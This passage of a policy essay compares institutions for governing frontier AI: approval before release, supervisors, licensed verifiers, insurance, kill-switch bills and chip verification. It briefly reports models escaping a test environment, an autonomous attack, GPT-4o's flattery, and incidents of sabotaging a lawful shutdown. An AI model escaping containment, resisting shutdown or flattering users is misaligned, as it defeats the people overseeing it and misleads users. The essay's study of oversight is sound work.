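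The average is also a poor measure of how well the instruments protect the public. If one law dealt with a risk thoroughly and the other 20 instruments ignored it, that risk would average 3 ÷ 21, or about 0.14, even though everyone the law covered would be protected. The average is also lowered by scores of 0 on subjects an instrument was never meant to address, such as unemployment in a company's policy on dangerous models. The distribution is more informative than the average because it shows how rarely anyone has combined specific duties with a way to enforce them.

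Franklin concludes that more voluntary frameworks would add little, and that what is lacking is institutions able to monitor, audit and punish. The accord provides some auditing but no punishment. It would be hard to score because the definition of a 3 includes provisions "backed by audits", but most people would not call an audit that a company designs for itself enforcement.

### The case for voluntary rules

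The best argument for the accord is speed. The companies went from an idea at a dinner to a signed text in about a week, and they promised to hire auditors within roughly three months of signing. Illinois's mandatory audits start a year after that. Because the technology changes every few months, a weak check now may prevent more harm than a strong one in 2028. The accord also gives auditors practice. A firm that spends 2027 learning to examine a frontier developer should do a better job when the law requires it, and too few firms currently have that experience.

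Expertise is another advantage, since developers know the most about their own systems. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because of their complexity. That overstates the difficulty, since government institutes in Britain and the United States already test frontier models. In Franklin's scores, Anthropic's policy averaged 2.3 on alignment and control, against 1.3 for the EU AI Act, and 2.3 on security and conflict, against 0.5. Google DeepMind's framework matched Anthropic's on both. The two policies scored lower on risks that reflect badly on the companies. On governance and institutional risks, which include regulatory capture and the concentration of AI development in a few labs, Anthropic's scored 1.3 and DeepMind's 1.0. On economic and systemic risks, they scored 0.3 and 0.

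Voluntary rules can also become law. The accord suggests that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps", and Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". California's SB 53 has already codified safety frameworks. A signatory that wrote its new audit into its framework would therefore have to carry out the audit or publicly justify dropping it.

Voluntary promises can also delay laws. Trump opposes new federal safety rules and cited the industry's "tremendous self-policing" when he announced the accord. Legislators who want to avoid a difficult vote could make the same argument. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the risks. If Congress does not later adopt the accord's audits, the accord may look like a substitute for action rather than a first step.

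Victims can sue without waiting for Congress to pass a law. OpenAI faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs rely on a California computer-crime law and argue that the models' autonomy does not excuse the company. Anthropic has warned potential investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". These legal risks do not depend on the accord, but the accord could make some lawsuits easier. A company that advertised an independent audit and never commissioned one would risk a claim for deception. However, the vagueness of the commitments protects companies, because one that paid for a superficial audit could truthfully say that it had been audited.

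The accord might matter more in a negligence case. Courts often consider what others in an industry do when they judge whether a company took reasonable care. If the hospital sued a developer that had no outside auditor, the hospital's lawyers could point out that six leading companies had agreed in writing that frontier developers should have one. They could try that argument even if the developer had refused to sign.

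## Proposals for institutions that could work within these limits

Most plans for governing frontier AI depend on the same scarce resources. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared five American proposals and found that most relied on people with AI skills and on established processes and frameworks, though the proposals differed on which techniques best reduce risk. A shortage of good evaluators would therefore weaken several institutions at once, whatever their legal form.

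### Approval before release

On 10 June 2026, the day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US government should be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration. He had previously favoured transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, but he now thought the evidence, especially on hacking, justified binding rules. Under his proposal, a qualified outsider would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

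Anthropic (2026) supplied the details in a framework it published with the essay. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. One version would let a government agency act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
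- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards on.

The agency could then fine the developer, forbid further releases until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. This is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests, because a developer could normally release a model without waiting for a certificate. A stricter scheme would forbid each release until an independent auditor had found that the model met a government standard. Either version would mainly help to make developers comply, although the required tests would also find some faults.

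OpenAI had published a weaker plan eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a release, and most of what the plan needs, including the institutions that would do the assessing, does not exist yet. Anthropic's plan also depends on institutions that do not exist yet.

Koonin doubts that release tests would work at all, because the risks are too broad, people use models in too many ways and the technology changes too fast. As an invented example of an imperfect test, suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and testers catch 60% of the dangerous ones but wrongly fail 10% of the safe ones. They would stop three dangerous models, miss two and delay nine or ten safe ones. Those delays would be justified if the danger were a new pathogen, but not if it were rude answers.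 Delays can also lead to deaths or financial losses, since defenders may be waiting for the same model. Being able to reverse a release helps with the two missed models, as long as the developer still hosts them.

Political abuse is a more serious worry after the June order against Fable 5. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the government's voluntary testing scheme had already become involuntary licensing in practice. If he is right, rejecting Amodei's plan would leave the United States with licensing that has no written criteria, which is worse than licensing with written criteria. To limit abuse, Anthropic's framework would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike, let developers go to court quickly, and bar officials from acting on their own view of the risk.

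That last protection would leave the agency with no grounds to act if the evaluator missed a danger but the paperwork was in order, even if the agency's own scientists had found the danger. Allowing officials to order a second evaluation would reduce this problem without giving them unlimited discretion.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The thresholds partly address this charge because most start-ups fall below them. But they also exempt a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, and Anthropic suggests adding a threshold based on what a model can do.

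### Supervisors who stay with one company

Supervisors could follow a developer all year, whereas an approval decision reflects only one moment. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* describes officials who have extensive rights to information, monitor a company continuously and come to know it in depth. They may or may not work on its premises. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and moves them after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the staff.

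Supervision would mainly improve the chance of finding a fault. In July 2026, a supervisor at Anthropic could have asked who was reading the logs in which the false police tip sat for 72 days. Supervisors could also compel changes if they had the legal power.

Koonin accepts that supervision could bring confidential disclosure and early fixes, but objects that AI companies, unlike banks, can leave. But governments created most of what ties banks to their supervisors, and they could create similar ties for AI companies. A legislature could make supervision a condition of selling to hospitals and public agencies, or of buying advanced chips in bulk. These conditions would not reach a foreign company that already has its chips and gives its model weights away.

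Supervisors also have a lot of discretion. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues that supervision might best manage the risks without stifling innovation. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* would use it only where no other kind of regulation can do the job, the goal outweighs the risks of giving officials such discretion, and supervision could succeed.

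Supervision can fail even when the regulated companies cannot escape it, as happened in banking. Tarullo (2026) recalls that the American bank failures of March 2023 led the authorities to take extraordinary measures over one weekend to stop the panic from spreading. Congress later held a hearing called "A Failure of Supervision". The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. AI supervisors would need clear deadlines and a duty to escalate, or they too could find a fault and wait to act on it.

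### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets" to address the shortage of expertise in government. The state decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private organisations to check for it, and developers must pay one of them. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that private verifiers are closer to the technology than an agency is, and that competition should push them to keep their methods current. The scheme would mostly help with finding faults, and the state would still have to act on what the verifiers found.

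Legislators have begun to adopt the idea. Connecticut created a pilot in 2026 under which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully shield it. California's SB 813, which failed, would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill's sponsors took seven weeks to develop it from the relevant part of the Great American AI Act draft. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

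The bill also has larger fines than the state laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million per violation per day, which removes the doubt about whether a month-long breach counts once or 30 times. But the maximum for a month-long violation would be about $30 million, still less than the $100 million that the developer in the earlier example gained by skipping a month of tests.

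LawAI criticizes these schemes because developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Suppose five licensed verifiers have a 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% chance of finding a certain fault. A developer that wants an easy audit will choose the one with a 50% chance. If enforcement and rollback each work 80% of the time, the corrective capacity is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. Assigning verifiers at random would raise the average chance of detection to 70% and the corrective capacity to about 0.45. It would also keep the strictest verifier from losing all its clients, which would push the others to lower their standards to keep theirs.

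Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators on their rigour and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases, with a common industry fund to pay them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this. Esther Duflo and other economists worked with the state's pollution regulator, which randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than ordinary ones to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Rechecking is harder in AI, where a second team may also fail to trigger a rare fault, but assignment and payment would work in much the same way.

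Another version would put a single industry body in charge. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Lawfare reports that Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI in the summer of 2026, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop another such plan. Stockbrokers generally cannot deal with the public unless they join FINRA, so compulsory membership would give AI companies the kind of dependence that Koonin says they lack, and would leave them no laxer body to join.

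The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls an earlier complaint in the same newspaper that bodies like FINRA are opaque, unaccountable and use powers that belong to government. It still supports one for AI because ordinary federal rulemaking is too slow. With so few frontier developers, the members might also write rules that suit themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* expects the outcome to depend on design choices. The most important choice is probably who appoints the board.

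All these schemes assume that enough competent verifiers exist. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that there is no independent private market for verification yet, so the government should do the checking first, gradually hand it over to private verifiers, and always keep the power to act. This is sensible, but it brings back the hiring problem that private verifiers were supposed to solve.

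### Liability, insurance and what remains without enforcement

LawAI would use compulsory liability insurance instead of verifiers paid by developers. An insurer that overlooks a danger loses its own money, so it has a reason to look carefully. In another essay, LawAI points out that American insurers paid to develop safety standards for electrical equipment and crash ratings for cars. Those ratings and the insurers' lobbying for airbags contributed to a 90% fall in traffic deaths per mile over the twentieth century, as did better roads and medicine.

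Premiums alone might not change developers' behavior much. If a developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, the fair premium would be about $10 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save $5 million a year, which hardly matters to a company with $50 billion in revenue. An insurer's power to refuse cover matters much more. Where insurance is compulsory, a developer that no insurer will cover has to stop or improve, so the scheme could both find problems and force developers to act on them. The law would need to prevent developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary.

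Many insurers now want to cover less AI risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes the withdrawal as a lost opportunity, because insurers that price risk well can reward careful companies and spread good practice. Their reluctance is partly reasonable, since they have little history from which to price a catastrophe and one faulty model could harm thousands of customers on the same day. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for the damage. *LawAI Research Notes I* argues that insurers can counter this by making the company bear part of each loss, charging more for higher risks and inspecting the company directly, but that gaps remain where many losses occur at once or a company cannot pay.

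Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme called shared residual liability to fill the second gap. If a developer with $20 billion in assets and insurance caused $100 billion in damage, its four competitors might each owe $20 billion of the remainder. Every company would have a reason to share safety tools with the others. A careful company could reasonably object to paying for a reckless one, but it would also have a strong reason to report that company early. American nuclear operators already share losses in a similar way. If an accident costs more than the responsible plant's insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, though no accident has yet been large enough to test this.

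Insurers also appear in Khodjaev's "governance residual", his term for what can still influence AI after formal enforcement has failed. The residual also includes courts that force companies to disclose information, agencies that govern adjacent infrastructure, and states that manage their own dependence. He presents all of these as a last resort and not as a form of control.

Each of these institutions could act in the hospital case. A court could make the developer hand over its misuse records, though this might take years. A health regulator could require hospitals to keep offline backups. A government could refuse to buy any AI service that it could not replace within a month, which would keep the disruption from later withdrawals manageable. Insurers could make all of these a condition of cover for the hospitals. Most of these measures apply to users and their surroundings, so they remain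 useful when the model is a downloaded copy that nobody can recall. Khodjaev proposes them because he thinks the time for correction has passed, but they are just as useful alongside regulators who can still act.

### Rollback prepared in advance

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* treats the June order as a sign that the government had no procedure ready for handling a dangerous model. Preparing such a procedure would mainly strengthen the last step, which is undoing a deployment.

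Developers can take some steps without new laws. They can release a model in stages, so that few people depend on it when the first faults appear. If a fault shows up once in 10,000 conversations, a first stage of 100,000 conversations would contain about ten examples. A staged release should catch faults like GPT-4o's flattery, but not the hospital attackers, who may not get access until full release. Developers can also publish what would trigger a restriction, so that customers know what to expect, but keep the exact thresholds private, so that attackers cannot stay just below them.

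A law could make some preparation compulsory. Two members of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training cost more than $100 million. They would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users and shut it down completely. They would also have 15 days to report certain incidents, including any in which a model's unintended conduct killed ten people, caused $100 million in damage or sabotaged a lawful shutdown. The thresholds for deaths and damage are much lower than those in the state laws. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following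 OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, the Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

Anyone who defied an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, about 15 times what a company at the revenue threshold earns from its model each day. But a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. If half of that came from the model, the company would lose more by obeying than by paying the fine. Anthropic's framework avoids this problem by scaling penalties with global revenue.

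An emergency power can also be abused, and Anthropic suggests that an order should lapse after a set period unless a court upholds it. With a 14-day limit, the order of 12 June against Fable 5 would have expired on 26 June, four days before the government lifted the controls. Customers would have gained little time, but officials would have had to show a judge their evidence or let the order end. Some of that evidence would be secret and a judge may find it hard to assess, so the court would need closed hearings and its own technical expert.

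TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the problem of businesses that depend on a model the government shuts down. Fallbacks can reduce the disruption if they work, but banking suggests that written plans often don't. After the 2008 crisis, large American banks had to write plans for failing without a public rescue, and in 2016 regulators found the plans of five of the eight biggest banks not credible. A hospital and its AI supplier could learn more about whether a fallback works by switching to it for an hour twice a year than by filing a written plan.

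### Resilience and Koonin's realist agenda

Some models will stay in use whatever a regulator orders. Governments can still reduce the damage these models do:

expected harm = (1 − C) × D

where C is the corrective capacity and D is the damage a harmful deployment would do if nobody corrected it. (The formula assumes that a successful correction prevents all the harm.) If C is only 0.1, halving D reduces the expected harm as much as raising C to 0.55 would. For copied weights, where C is close to zero, reducing D is almost the only option.

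Koonin bases his policy agenda on this kind of reasoning. He makes six recommendations:

- Admit openly that no government can control AI development everywhere.
- Require developers in the United States to keep detailed records of capabilities, tests and incidents, and show them in confidence to a government body.
- Invest in defences, including protection for critical infrastructure and model weights.
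- Keep American companies at the frontier, since someone will be there anyway.
- Seek international agreements only on narrow issues that others can check.
- Pay for interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model.

His second recommendation resembles the state laws but would give officials better access. He warns that badly designed paperwork could turn into "compliance theater". His last recommendation could eventually make audits much stronger, because an auditor who could read a model's internal workings would rely less on its behavior in tests.

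Anthropic's framework proposes a longer list of defences. It recommends sending engineers to regional hospitals, water utilities and school districts that cannot afford their own security teams. It also proposes funding the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as it does now, each in under seven days. Against biological attacks, it recommends that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and that governments stockpile reusable respirators. These measures would also help against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics, so they are worth having even if fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated.

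Resilience moves the burden from the companies that create a risk to the people exposed to it. A small hospital did not choose to face AI hackers, and it may have nobody to install software updates. Public money or a levy on developers could pay for that help, but the change would still take time. Anthropic says that the most important investments take years and that no one can improvise them in a crisis. It also admits that plans for resilience against loss of control are much less developed.

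The recommendation that democratic countries stay ahead is harder to defend. Koonin argues that they would at least impose some transparency on the companies at the frontier. But if every government reasons this way, they will race each other and have less time for testing, and once someone steals an American model's weights, they are as easy to copy as any others. His argument is stronger as a warning against rules that slow down one country but not its competitors.

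### Verification between countries

A treaty limiting the training of dangerous models would need a way to check whether countries were complying. Chips and data centres are the most promising things to inspect. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists capacities that governments might need, including monitoring large computing sites, tracking sales of chips to consumers, placing inspectors inside AI companies, and confirming that chip factories have shut down or can build controls into their products. Some chips might run existing models but be unsuitable for training new ones.

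Inspectors might count the chips at each registered site, confirm their location and compare the site's records with its electricity use. The largest sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, roughly as much as 58,000 American homes. It is much harder to establish from outside what the chips are doing, so inspectors would also need access to records or some trusted way for a chip to report the size of its task.

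Smaller sites are harder to verify. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, proposed a treaty that would ban groups of more than 16 H100-class chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect many universities and ordinary businesses. Developers might still get around the limit by spreading training across many small sites. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion parameters on computers connected over the internet, some of them with consumer graphics cards. That model was far from the frontier, which suggests that verification could slow the most expensive training long before it could stop all training.

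The political obstacles are at least as large. Chatham House argues that the United States sees no reason to restrain its own industry by treaty and that China cannot give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. It adds that lasting international rules may come only after a crisis. In September 2026 the US government announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents, which could build some trust but do not give anyone inspection rights.

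Counting chips would be less intrusive than examining weights, so a first agreement could omit weight inspections. Such an agreement would prevent some dangerous models from being trained unnoticed, but it would do nothing about models that already exist. Preparing the methods now would be useful even if Chatham House is right, because governments that wanted a treaty after a disaster would not have to spend years inventing a way to check compliance.

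Koonin prefers agreements limited to particular uses of AI. He suggests banning lethal weapons without meaningful human control, AI that designs biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on the systems that command nuclear forces. Few people would lose anything valuable under such bans, so governments could sustain them. His model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he considers better than nothing even though some members have violated it.

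Agreements on particular uses of AI would be easier to sign than a limit on training, but some would be no easier to verify. An inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for a human decision before attacking. DNA screening is the most practical of these measures, since a synthesis company can refuse a suspicious order whatever model the customer used. Governments can also pursue both approaches, and they can ban AI-designed pathogens before they have counted the world's chips to enforce a limit on training.

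### The seven proposals compared

The ratings below are judgements about what each proposal could do if it worked as intended. The last column covers American law, because the European Commission can already evaluate models and order recalls.

| Proposal | Finding the fault | Compelling the developer | Undoing the harm | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Some | Strong | Some, for hosted models | Yes |
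| Continuous supervision | Strong | Some, if supervisors can give orders | Little | Yes, unless the company consents |
| Licensed private verifiers | Strong, if developers cannot choose them | Little without a regulator | None | Yes, to license them and make their use compulsory |
| Liability and insurance | Some | Some, mainly by refusing cover | Pays victims but does not withdraw the model | Not for ordinary lawsuits, but yes for compulsory insurance or shared liability |
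| Rollback prepared in advance | Some, through staged release | Some, through emergency orders | Strong, for hosted models | Not for developers' own plans, but yes for orders with time limits and appeal |
| Resilience and Koonin's agenda | Some, through required records | Little | Limits the damage, even from open weights | Partly, and much of it needs public money |
| International verification | Some, for large training runs | Some, if countries enforce it | None for existing models | Yes, and a treaty |
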